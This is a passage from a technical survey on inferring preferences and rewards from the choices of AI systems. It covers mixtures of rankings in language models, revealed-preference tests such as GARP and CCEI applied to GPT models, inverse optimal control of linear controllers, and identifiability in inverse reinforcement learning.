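Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several sets of preferences and draws one of them each time it answers. They fitted up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores per model, each with its own weight and its own probability that the answer is a coin flip instead of being based on the scores. The table gives the *effective* number of sets, which is 1 if one set has all the weight and 5 if five sets share it equally.

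| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

\* The fitting procedure did not converge properly.

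The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single set of scores did, with a fifth of the pairs held out at a time. It helped most on half-lives and the car dilemmas. In human answers to the dilemmas, it found one group (59%) that protected children and pregnant women and another (26%) that protected law-abiding people of high status. Gemma 4 31B had a single set of scores, which resembled the first group.

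The extra sets do not always represent values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two sets with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its largest set. Denver has only one population, so this looks more like confusion about a fact than a conflict between preferences.

The explanation also does not account for eight of the 28 cases, in which the fit found only one set of scores although the transitivity test had rejected a single set with i.i.d. noise. On half-lives, Gemma 3 12B had about twice the excess violation of GPT-OSS 20B, yet the fit found one set for Gemma and two for GPT-OSS. Something else must cause the violations in such cases, perhaps noise that varies between items. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish correlated noise from several rankings.

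The counts near five are uncertain too, because the fit allowed no more than five sets. In simulations with known answers, recovery was almost perfect for one set but worse for five, especially for sets with little weight. Recovery failed when there were many similar sets, or when most of the answers were coin flips.

### How much several rankings can explain

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) show in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* that *n* − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a choice function on *n* options, if the ranking may vary from menu to menu.

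The construction starts with any option that the system does not pick from the full menu, called the reserve. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and the reserve second. If the system picks an option other than the reserve, the ranking with that option first explains the pick. If it picks the reserve, the menu must be missing at least one option, and the ranking with a missing option first makes the reserve the best one available.

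For the system that takes the task of middle length, A can be the reserve, which gives the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B. The second ranking explains why the system picks A from {A, B}, and the first explains all its other picks. Two rankings are enough to explain any of the 24 choice functions on three tasks, so finding that two rankings explain a system's picks among three tasks would be uninformative.

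When there are many options, it is informative to find that a few rankings explain a system's choices, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that the share of choice functions that need fewer than *n* − 1 rankings approaches zero as the number of options, *n*, grows. But the number of rankings is a poor guide to how simple the system is. For example, always taking the second-best option is a simple rule, but explaining it takes five rankings when there are 20 options, and the number grows with the logarithm of *n*.

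A stricter theory is that the system draws a ranking at random, with the same probabilities for every menu, and picks the option ranked highest. No ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences. Under any mixture of rankings, the three pick rates can therefore add up to at most 200%. The earlier rates of 73%, 73% and 38% (for C over A) add up to 184%, so a mixture can explain them. Rates of 90% each would add up to 270%, which would rule out the theory.

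Even if a mixture fits, the observer may not be able to tell which mixture it is, especially from pairs alone. A system that ranks the tasks A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half picks each task from every pair 50% of the time, and so does one that draws from all six rankings equally. Offering all three tasks at once would separate them, because only the second system ever picks B. Chawla and colleagues used only pairs, so their components depend on the assumption that each one follows the Bradley–Terry curve.

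Sometimes no menu helps. Susan, Golrezaei and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models*, prove that different mixtures can produce identical frequencies on every menu, so an observer who selects the menus and repeats them for ever still can't tell the mixtures apart. Here are two such systems, each of which follows its two rankings half the time:

- System 1 follows A, B, C, D or B, A, D, C.
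- System 2 follows A, B, D, C or B, A, C, D.

Suppose one system ranks the options A, B, C, D or B, A, D, C, with equal probability at each pick, and a second system does the same with A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Both systems always pick A or B when either is available, and pick each half the time when both are available. From {C, D}, they also pick each option half the time. An observer can't tell whether preferring A to B goes together with preferring C to D, because no single pick reveals both preferences. The construction needs at least four options because it swaps the lower parts of two rankings that have the same top options in a different order.

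Susan and colleagues show that the frequencies do identify how often any given set of options fills the top places, in any order, and how often each remaining option comes next. In the example, A and B always fill the top two places, and C comes third half the time. This information is enough to predict the frequencies on every menu.

The proof assumes each customer makes only one choice. An observer of a language model could ask for two choices in the same conversation, which might show whether the two preferences tend to occur together. That would work only if the model kept to one ranking throughout the conversation and its first answer did not influence its second.

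### Finding the closest single ranking

An observer may still want the ranking that disagrees with the fewest comparisons, as the Kemeny-minimising estimator in the previous section requires. This ranking is hard to compute when there are many options. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has found such a method.

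Approximate answers can be just as hard to find if the observer has compared only some of the pairs. A ranking drawn at random agrees with half the comparisons on average. In 2008 Venkatesan Guruswami, Rajsekar Manokaran and Prasad Raghavendra showed that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing noticeably more than half is NP-hard, even when some ranking agrees with nearly all the comparisons. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on a standard approximation method (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof of the conjecture in October 2026.

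Comparing every pair makes the best ranking much easier to approximate. Finding it exactly is still NP-hard, but Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that a fast method can come within any chosen percentage of the smallest possible number of disagreements. For 20 tasks, a computer can find the best ranking exactly by ranking each of the roughly one million subsets of the tasks, using the results for smaller subsets to rank larger ones.

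The least-squares scores from the Hodge decomposition are easy to compute even for thousands of options, but they can give a different answer from the ranking that disagrees with the fewest comparisons. If the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are all 1, least squares gives the three options equal scores. The rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B each disagree with only one comparison, and the data don't favour any of them over the others.

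## Policies that output a quantity

Many AI systems output a quantity instead of choosing from a list of options. A network that steers a car outputs an angle, and a network that manages a budget outputs an amount for each purchase. Such a network follows a *policy*, a rule that maps the system's situation to an action. Each output is a choice among infinitely many options, but it shows only which option the system ranks first, not how it ranks the others.

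### Many utility functions with the same peak

Suppose a network reads a patient's blood test, calculates a number *s* and always gives a dose of *a* = *s* milligrams. This policy maximises −(*a* − *s*)², but also −(*a* − *s*)⁴ and any other function that peaks at *s*, such as one that loses four points for every milligram below *s* and one point for every milligram above. Observing more patients doesn't distinguish between these functions, because each dose shows only where the peak is for that patient.

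The observer could limit the doses to an interval. If utility falls steadily on both sides of the peak, the system picks *s* when the interval contains it, and otherwise picks the end nearest to *s*. All three functions predict these picks. Intervals therefore can't show whether the system prefers *s* − 1 or *s* + 2, since any interval that contains both doses also contains *s*. The observer can find out by offering only those two doses. Under the two symmetric functions, the system picks *s* − 1, which is closer to the peak. Under the lopsided one, it picks *s* + 2, which loses two points instead of four.

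Choices from menus of doses cannot distinguish the square from the fourth power, because both rank doses by their distance from *s*. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see choices between lotteries over doses, as with the three tasks in the first section.

These tests need a system that takes the menu as an input, which many networks don't. If an engineer cuts off a network's output at the edge of an allowed range, the resulting dose reflects the engineer's rule, not what the network would have chosen if the range had been an input.

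### Varying the budget

A system can take prices and a budget as input, and this constraint forces it to trade one quantity against another. Suppose an AI agent has $30 a day to buy rice and beans for a school kitchen.

| Day | Price of rice per kg | Price of beans per kg | Agent buys | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 4 kg rice, 13 kg beans | $27 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 11 kg rice, 8 kg beans | $21 |

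On Monday, the agent could have bought Tuesday's food and had $3 left to buy more. If more food is always better, it must strictly prefer Monday's purchase to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday it could have bought Monday's food and had $9 left, so it must also strictly prefer Tuesday's purchase to Monday's. No utility function that rises with both goods fits these two purchases.

The general condition is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. A purchase is directly revealed preferred to another if the system could have afforded the other one at the time, and it is revealed preferred if a chain of such comparisons links the two. GARP requires that if *x* is revealed preferred to *y*, the system never buys *y* when *x* would have cost less than it spent. Comparing purchases two at a time is enough when there are two goods, but with three or more, a cycle can run through several purchases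 even though no two of them conflict.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that this condition is all that utility maximisation requires of such data. According to his theorem, as stated in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026), a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if a continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes each purchase the best one the system could afford. A function is concave if it never lies below the straight line between two of its points, which for a single good means that each extra unit adds no more utility than the last. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that if any utility function without flat regions fits the purchases, a concave one does too. Purchases from ordinary budgets therefore can't rule out a concave utility function.

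To find such a function, the observer looks for a utility *U* for each purchase and a positive number λ for each day, the value of an extra dollar that day. For every two purchases *i* and *j*, these must satisfy

*U*ᵢ ≤ *U*ⱼ + λⱼ × (cost of purchase *i* on day *j* − amount spent on day *j*)

The utility of purchase *i* can exceed that of purchase *j* by at most the value of the extra money *i* would have cost on day *j*. These inequalities are linear, so a computer can solve them quickly.

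The inequalities usually have many solutions. Suppose the agent had instead bought 14 kg of rice and 8 kg of beans on Monday, and 8 kg of rice and 14 kg of beans on Tuesday. Each purchase would have cost $36 on the other day, which is more than the agent could have afforded. The inequalities then allow either purchase to have the higher utility, so the observer can't tell which one the agent prefers.

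The two purchases still limit what a consistent agent can do next. Suppose that on Wednesday both goods cost $1 per kg and the budget is $22, exactly enough for either earlier purchase. If the agent bought 15 kg of rice and 7 kg of beans, it would be choosing them over Monday's purchase. But on Monday it spent $30 on that purchase when it could have bought the 15 kg of rice and 7 kg of beans for $29. GARP rules out this reversal, and similar reasoning rules out every purchase with less than 8 or more than 14 kg of rice. Without GARP, the agent could have bought anything from 0 to 22 kg of rice. Varian proposed forecasts of this kind, which give a range instead of a single value. More budgets narrow the range, but a finite number of them generally leaves the utility function only partially identified.

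### What a whole demand function adds

A *demand function* gives the system's purchase for every combination of prices and budget. An observer who knew the whole function would have little ambiguity left about the system's preference. *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2024) describes the classical result, published by Andreu Mas-Colell in 1977, that as more purchases are observed, the preferences that fit them converge to the true preference. This result requires conditions on how smoothly demand changes, much like the convergence theorem for pairs in an earlier section, and it recovers only an ordinal preference.

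A whole demand function also allows a test that uses its slopes. Suppose the price of beans rises by a cent and the observer raises the budget just enough for the agent to afford its old purchase. The resulting change in rice must equal the change in beans when the price of rice rises by a cent with the same compensation. If *x*ᵢ is the amount of good *i*, *p*ᵢ its price and *m* the budget, this *symmetry condition* is

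∂*x*ᵢ/∂*p*ⱼ + *x*ⱼ ∂*x*ᵢ/∂*m* = ∂*x*ⱼ/∂*p*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ ∂*x*ⱼ/∂*m*

Symmetry is the continuous counterpart of the rule that log-odds must sum to zero around a loop. If the observer moves the prices gradually around a loop and keeps adjusting the budget to cover exactly the changing cost of the agent's current purchase, a consistent agent ends with the budget it started with. If symmetry fails, some loops leave the agent with a larger or smaller budget. With two goods, symmetry holds automatically for any agent that spends its whole budget and buys the same things when all prices and the budget double.

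Nobody observes a whole demand function, so Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra asked in 2006 how well an observer can learn one from random samples. Using the PAC framework described earlier, they first showed that no finite number of samples is enough if the observer assumes only that utility is increasing and concave, as Balcan, Daniely and colleagues note in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (2014).

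Suppose prices stay constant and the agent has $30 one day, $30.01 the next, then $30.02, and so on. It can afford each day's purchase on any later day but not on any earlier one, so no cycle can occur. It could buy only rice with $30, only beans with $30.01 and only rice again with $30.02 without violating GARP. The observer can therefore infer nothing about the mixture of goods the agent will buy with the next budget, however many of these budgets they have seen.

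Demand becomes learnable if it can't change too abruptly. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, extend Beigman and Vohra's positive result to a bound for ℓ goods. Let *L* be the most that a purchase can change per unit of change in prices and budget. To predict purchases with an average error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observer needs a number of samples at most proportional to

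(1/ε²) × (ln²(1/ε) × (*L*/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ))

If we ignore the logarithm, halving the error multiplies the main term by 32 with two goods and by 8,192 with ten. The observer also has to know *L*, which is difficult to determine for human shoppers. For a neural network, anyone with access to the weights can calculate an upper limit on *L*, although it may be far too high.

The same bound indicates how many budgets a GARP test needs. With enough samples, every smooth demand function that fits them is probably close to the system's own. If the system is far from all consistent demand functions, none of them will fit, and the system will fail the test. The test may need far fewer budgets in practice. In simulations with four goods, artificial consumers had demands that violated symmetry by varying amounts. Halving the violation raised the number of budgets needed for 90% of these consumers to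 fail the test by only about 37%. Prices in these simulations varied more than they usually do in real data, which made violations easier to detect.

### Near misses and flat peaks

A trained network only approximates the best action, so it can fail GARP even if it has learned a consistent preference. Suppose the kitchen agent wants equal amounts of rice and beans, and so should buy 10 kg of each at both Monday's and Tuesday's prices. If it actually buys 9.8 kg of rice and 10.1 kg of beans on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday, each purchase would have cost $29.70 on the other day. The agent has violated GARP because of errors of at most 200 grams.

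Researchers therefore measure how far a system is from consistency, usually with Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI). To calculate it, the observer multiplies every budget by a number *e* between 0 and 1 when working out what else the system could have afforded. A smaller *e* leaves fewer comparisons and so fewer conflicts. The CCEI is the largest *e* at which no violation remains (strictly, the upper limit of such values). The agent with the small errors has a CCEI of 0.99.

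For the first pair of purchases in the table, the index is 0.9. Tuesday's food would have cost 90% of the budget on Monday, and Monday's food would have cost 70% of the budget on Tuesday. Reducing *e* to 0.9 removes the first comparison, which is enough to break the cycle. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) explains the index in terms of waste. If the agent likes Tuesday's food at least as much as Monday's, it wasted 10% of its money on Monday, and if it prefers Monday's food, it wasted 30% on Tuesday. Whatever its utility function, it could have done as well on at least one of the days with a budget 10% smaller.

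A high CCEI is weaker evidence of a stable preference than it may seem. In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), Echenique constructs a chooser who switches between two preferences and whose score can improve as those preferences become more different. The score also depends on which budgets the experimenter offers, so scores from different experiments are hard to compare.

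Even with a perfect index, sizeable errors in the action would still be hard to rule out, because utility is usually almost flat near its peak and such errors lower it very little. Suppose a system's utility is the product of the amounts of rice and beans, so that spending half of the budget on each is best. If it spends 60% on rice instead, it wastes only 2% of its budget, since it could have reached the same utility with 2% less. Conversely, if an observer sees an even split and allows for 2% waste, the ideal share of rice could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Reducing the allowance to 0.1% still leaves a range of about 48% to 52%, because the possible error shrinks only with the square root of the allowance.

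Training has the same difficulty. A network trained to earn reward gains little by correcting small errors, so it may stop improving well short of the peak. The fourth-power function from the dosing example is even flatter near the peak than the square. An error of 0.1 milligrams lowers utility by 0.01 under the square but only 0.0001 under the fourth power. Larger errors for some patients might therefore suggest a flatter utility function, but they could also mean the network saw few such patients in training.

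A utility function can be fitted to choices if its form is assumed. In *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes*, Grześkiewicz (2025) adjusts the function's parameters to minimise waste, the difference between what a consumer spent and the least they could have spent to reach the same utility. This recovered the true parameters from noiseless simulated purchases when the function's form was known. But where utility is nearly flat around its peak, quite different parameters imply almost the same waste. If a consumer splits a budget evenly between two goods, parameters that make 45% the ideal share for one of them would raise the measured waste by only about 0.5% of the budget, which noise could easily hide.

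### Testing language models with budgets

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) first ran this kind of test on a language model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at 25 randomly drawn sets of prices. They used four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. They repeated each set of 25 choices 100 times and gave the same tasks to people.

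| Goods | GPT runs with no violation of GARP | Average CCEI, GPT | Average CCEI, people | Average CCEI, GPT with prices restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 |
| Now or later | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 |
| Self or stranger | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 |

The test could detect random choice well, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But a system can also satisfy GARP by following a simple rule, such as always spending half of its points on each good, because those purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. Chen and colleagues checked that GPT bought relatively less of a good when its price rose, but an even split passes that check too, since the same points buy less of a more expensive good. Their fitted utility functions are better evidence against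 an even split, because they imply that GPT also moved points towards the cheaper good.

The drop in the last column is more worrying. The researchers changed only how they stated the prices, from how many units one point buys to how many points one unit costs. The budgets were the same, so no utility function over the goods can explain the drop. GPT-3.5's average scores also fell, to between 0.780 and 0.908, when it had to choose from 11 listed options. People became less consistent too, but the change was smaller. The near-perfect scores therefore describe GPT-3.5 when it is asked in a particular way.

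Later models were less fragile. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave 25 two-good budgets to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B). Average scores ranged from 0.953 for Llama on risk to 1.000 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek on the same task. Putting all 25 questions in one prompt made the small models less consistent but did not affect the larger two. Listing options also lowered the small models' scores. Giving a model a persona, such as an occupation, had no significant effect on consistency, although it changed what the models chose in separate economic games. Wen (2025), whom Andrews cites, found that roles such as "economist" made choices considerably less consistent, so the effect of personas seems to depend on the set-up.

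Chen and colleagues used two goods and a limited number of budgets. Andrews argues that GARP could be a stricter test in richer settings, since a language model can answer far more questions than a person. He also proposes using 1 − CCEI as a penalty in training. A model trained this way might pass the test whatever it preferred, and Andrews stresses that consistency does not limit which goal a system has. The model's choices would still help an observer narrow down its utility function.

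More goods alone would make the test weaker. In an example by Crawford and Tian with two budgets, 82% of all possible pairs of purchases satisfy GARP with two goods, and about 95% do with three. They prove that for any fixed number of budgets, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within limits and keep varying. A violation requires a cycle of purchases, each affordable when the system made the previous one. In every cycle, at least one purchase must be affordable at prices that are higher on average than those the system paid for it. That can happen only if the system spent unusually much on goods that are relatively cheap at the higher prices. When a random chooser spreads its money over hundreds of goods, such imbalances average out.

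Enough budgets can make up for this when there are only a few more goods. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) examined an experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 participants satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870. The researchers then trained Chronos-2, a forecasting network from Amazon, further on simulated purchases that satisfied GARP. This reduced its error in predicting the participants' purchases over the next five to 15 budgets by 17–18%. A model of consistent choice can evidently help predict the choices of people who fail an exact test of consistency.

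### What a controller's actions reveal about its costs

Engineers face the same inverse problem with controllers, such as an autopilot or a thermostat. A controller's actions affect the situations it responds to next, which makes rewards harder to infer in general, but the simplest case has an exact solution.

Let *x* be the distance from a target and *u* the controller's action, with

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *bu*

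If *a* is positive, the distance grows by itself, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a hand. The policy *u* = −*kx* pushes back in proportion to the distance, with *gain* *k*. Suppose the controller minimises the total of *qx*² + *ru*² over time, where *q* weights distance from the target and *r* weights effort. The observer knows *a* and *b*, measures *k* and wants to find *q* and *r*.

1. The lowest possible future cost from *x* has the form *Px*², because doubling *x* doubles every later distance and action and so quadruples the cost.
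2. The best action minimises *ru*² + 2*Pbxu*, the cost of the effort plus its effect on future cost. This gives *u* = −(*Pb*/*r*)*x*, so *P* = *rk*/*b*.
3. The future cost must fall exactly as fast as the controller pays the running cost, so *q* + *rk*² = 2*P*(*bk* − *a*).

Substituting the second result into the third gives

*q*/*r* = *k*² − 2*ak*/*b*

Only the ratio of the weights can be identified, because doubling both doubles every total cost and leaves the best policy unchanged. The next table uses *a* = *b* = 1 and a starting distance of 1.

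| Gain *k* | Total squared distance | Total squared effort | Implied *q*/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

A gain of 3 implies that being off target matters three times as much as effort. A gain of 1.5 gives a negative ratio, so no cost with positive weights explains it. As the table shows, a controller with this gain brings *x* back so slowly that it uses more effort in total than a gain of 2 would, and it also stays further from the target. A controller can therefore be inconsistent with the assumed form of its cost, unlike the dosing policy, which fits any function with the right peak.

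Here too, the cost is nearly flat around its minimum. Suppose the true ratio is 3 but imperfect training leaves a network with a gain of 2.5. Its total cost is less than 3% above the minimum, yet an observer who assumed the network was exactly optimal would use the formula to infer a ratio of 1.25. This is less than half the true value, so the observer would greatly underestimate how heavily its training weighted the target.

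In 1964, Rudolf Kalman posed the general question of which quadratic costs make a given linear controller optimal. He showed that a stabilising controller with a single action can be optimal only if its feedback doesn't amplify disturbances at any frequency. In the example, this requires a gain of at least 2.

With several state variables, the weights become matrices, *Q* for the state and *R* for the actions, and even their ratios may not be identified. Consider a cart with position *y* and velocity *v*, where the controller sets the acceleration. Adding 2*yv* to the controller's running cost does not change the best policy. Since *v* is the rate of change of *y*, the total of 2*yv* over time is the final value of *y*² minus its starting value. This total is the same for every controller that eventually brings the cart to rest at the target, so we can't tell from the controller's actions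 whether its cost includes the term.

A related problem arises if the observer doesn't know the target. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) notes that the observer can't recover the target in directions where deviations aren't penalised. For instance, if a controller is penalised only for errors in a drone's height, its actions don't reveal a target for the drone's horizontal position.

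An observer who only wants to predict the controller may not need the true cost. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) points out that a wrong *Q* is acceptable for this purpose if it gives the right gain. But the two costs for the cart can produce different behaviour if the task ends at a fixed time, since the cart may not have reached the target by then and the final value of *y*² depends on the policy.

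A deadline can also help to identify the cost. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) proves that if *R* is known and the task has a fixed end, how the controller's behaviour changes over time determines *Q*, under some technical conditions. If the observer must also infer a penalty on the final state, more than one cost can again fit the same behaviour. For example, adding 2*yv* to the cart's running cost and subtracting *y*² from its final penalty changes the total only by a constant. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) therefore fixes the scale and structure of the cost in advance. It then derives an index that is positive only if exactly one cost of that structure fits, at least when every deviation in the state carries a cost.

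More observations don't always narrow the possibilities. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, take the first step and plan again. An observer may know the quadratic cost weights *Q* and *R* but not the linear terms in the cost, which make the controller favour one direction over another. These terms shift the first action by the same amount in every state, so observing more states adds no information about them. With two state variables and one action, the observer has to infer three unknown linear weights from a single shift.

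These results also depend on which terms the cost may contain. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear feedback policy is optimal for some quadratic cost if the cost may include products of states and actions. For the controller with a gain of 1.5, one such cost is (*u* + 1.5*x*)², or *u*² + 3*xu* + 2.25*x*². This is the squared function from the dosing example with its sign reversed and *s* = −1.5*x*. It is zero when *u* = −1.5*x* and positive for any other action, so the controller minimises it, although no positive weights could explain this controller without the product term.

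## Rewards behind policies that act over time

Most AI agents act many times in a row, and each action affects the situations they face later. Linear controllers are a simple case, and the general model is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that gives a number to every action in every state. A *discount factor* γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer knows every part of this model except the reward function and tries to infer it from the policy.

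Suppose a cleaning robot is always in either the hall or the kitchen. Every minute it presses one of two buttons. The hall button puts it in the hall for the next minute, and the kitchen button puts it in the kitchen. Its reward is 1 for each minute in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, so the optimal policy is to press the kitchen button every time. With γ = 0.5, each minute counts half as much as the one before, so the total reward under this policy is 2 if the robot starts in the kitchen (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) and 1 if it starts in the hall (0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …).

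### A reward of zero fits every policy

An observer who sees the robot press the kitchen button every minute can't rule out that its reward is zero everywhere, because every policy would then have a total of zero and be optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that Stuart Russell noted in 1998 that inferring a reward from behaviour has no unique answer. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the largest margin, a rule that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. This rule excludes the zero reward only because the observer prefers large margins, since the robot's behaviour fits the zero reward and the chosen reward equally well.

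The robot might dislike the hall rather than like the kitchen, with a reward of −1 in the hall and 0 in the kitchen. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses a similar example to introduce the problem. The difference doesn't matter here, because subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every total by the same amount. It would matter if the robot could switch itself off and receive a reward of 0 from then on. A robot in the hall would then keep going if it liked the kitchen, but switch itself off at once if it disliked the hall.

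### Potential shaping

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a less obvious family of equivalent rewards in 1999. If each state *s* has a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, then adding γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ does not change the optimal policy, whatever the potentials are. For the robot, the potential could be 2 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall.

| Room now | Button | Original reward | Shaped reward |
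|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Hall | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Hall | Kitchen | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 |
| Kitchen | Hall | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |
| Kitchen | Kitchen | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0 |

The original reward is positive whenever the robot is in the kitchen. The shaped reward is positive when it enters the kitchen, negative when it leaves and zero when it stays. Pressing the kitchen button every time is still optimal, and its total reward starting from the hall is still 1. Starting from the kitchen, its total falls from 2 to 0, but every other policy's total from there also falls by 2.

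This is because the added terms cancel along any path. The first step adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀), the second adds γ times (γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)), and so on. Each potential is added in one step and subtracted in the next, leaving −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the robot starts. In the previous section, the extra term 2*yv* in the cart's cost cancelled in the same way.

### Policies that output probabilities

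As with noisy choices between options, an observer can use the probabilities in a policy to infer how much better one action is than another, but only if the observer knows where the randomness comes from. The usual assumption is *entropy regularisation*, which means that the system maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus at each step is −λ log π(*a*|*s*), where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s* and λ sets the size of the bonus.

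Under this assumption, the policy nearly determines the reward:

1. Let *V*(*s*) be the highest expected total from state *s*, including bonuses. Taking action *a* and then continuing optimally has the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*V*(*s*′)], where E is the average over possible next states.
2. The best probabilities follow the softmax rule from the section on noisy choice, with *Q* as the scores and λ as the temperature. This gives π(*a*|*s*) = *e*^((*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))/λ).
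3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*) − γE[*V*(*s*′)]

The observer can measure π but not *V*. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function *V*, the formula gives a reward for which the observed policy is optimal, and that every reward that fits has this form. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits an earlier, very similar result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of people making a series of choices.

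With *n* states and *k* actions, counting also shows that the policy leaves *n* unknowns in the reward function, one per state. The reward function consists of *nk* numbers, but the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

For the robot, let λ = 0.5. It now presses the kitchen button 73% of the time in either room, which rules out the zero reward, since a robot with no reward would press each button half the time. Two unknowns remain, *V*(hall) and *V*(kitchen). Raising both by the same amount only adds a constant to every reward, so the difference between them, *w*, is the only one that affects behaviour. Apart from the constant, the rewards that fit are exactly those that pay

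- *w* for each minute in the kitchen, and
- (1 − *w*)/2 for each press of the kitchen button.

The true reward has *w* = 1. The shaped reward in the table has *w* = −1, so it subtracts 1 for each minute in the kitchen and adds 1 for each press. With *w* = 0, the robot is rewarded only for pressing the kitchen button, not for being in either room. An observer can't distinguish these rewards by watching the same robot in the same building for longer. The observer also has to know λ to fix the scale of the rewards, just as scores could be measured only relative to the noise.

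### A new environment is a new menu

Cao and colleagues show that adding a second policy can identify the reward up to a constant, provided it comes from a system with the same reward but a different discount factor or a sufficiently different environment. They explain that a single policy mixes the immediate reward with the value of future states, and that a second policy can separate them.

An observer could change the robot's discount factor by changing the chance that its task ends after each press, if the robot takes that chance into account. A 50% chance of ending corresponds to γ = 0.5, and a 20% chance to γ = 0.8. The observer could instead change the environment by swapping the buttons' wires, so that the kitchen button leads to the hall and the hall button to the kitchen. The next table shows how often the robot would choose to go to the kitchen.

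| Reward | Original building | γ = 0.8 | Crossed wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per minute in the kitchen (*w* = 1) | 73% | 83% | 73% |
| 0.5 per press of the kitchen button (*w* = 0) | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| −1 per minute in the kitchen, 1 per press (*w* = −1) | 73% | 60% | 5% |

Either change reveals *w*, because every value of *w* gives a different percentage. The last column also shows that if someone recovered the third reward in the original building and used it to control a robot with crossed wires, the robot would stay out of the kitchen 95% of the time. They could not have detected this problem from the original data.

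This works because it changes the menu the robot chooses from. In the original building, the robot always chooses between the same two packages: the kitchen with a press of the kitchen button, or the hall with a press of the hall button. If it chooses the first, the observer can't tell which part of the package it likes. Crossing the wires attaches each room to the other button, which creates two new packages. Watching the robot for longer in the original building is like offering a system the same menu again.

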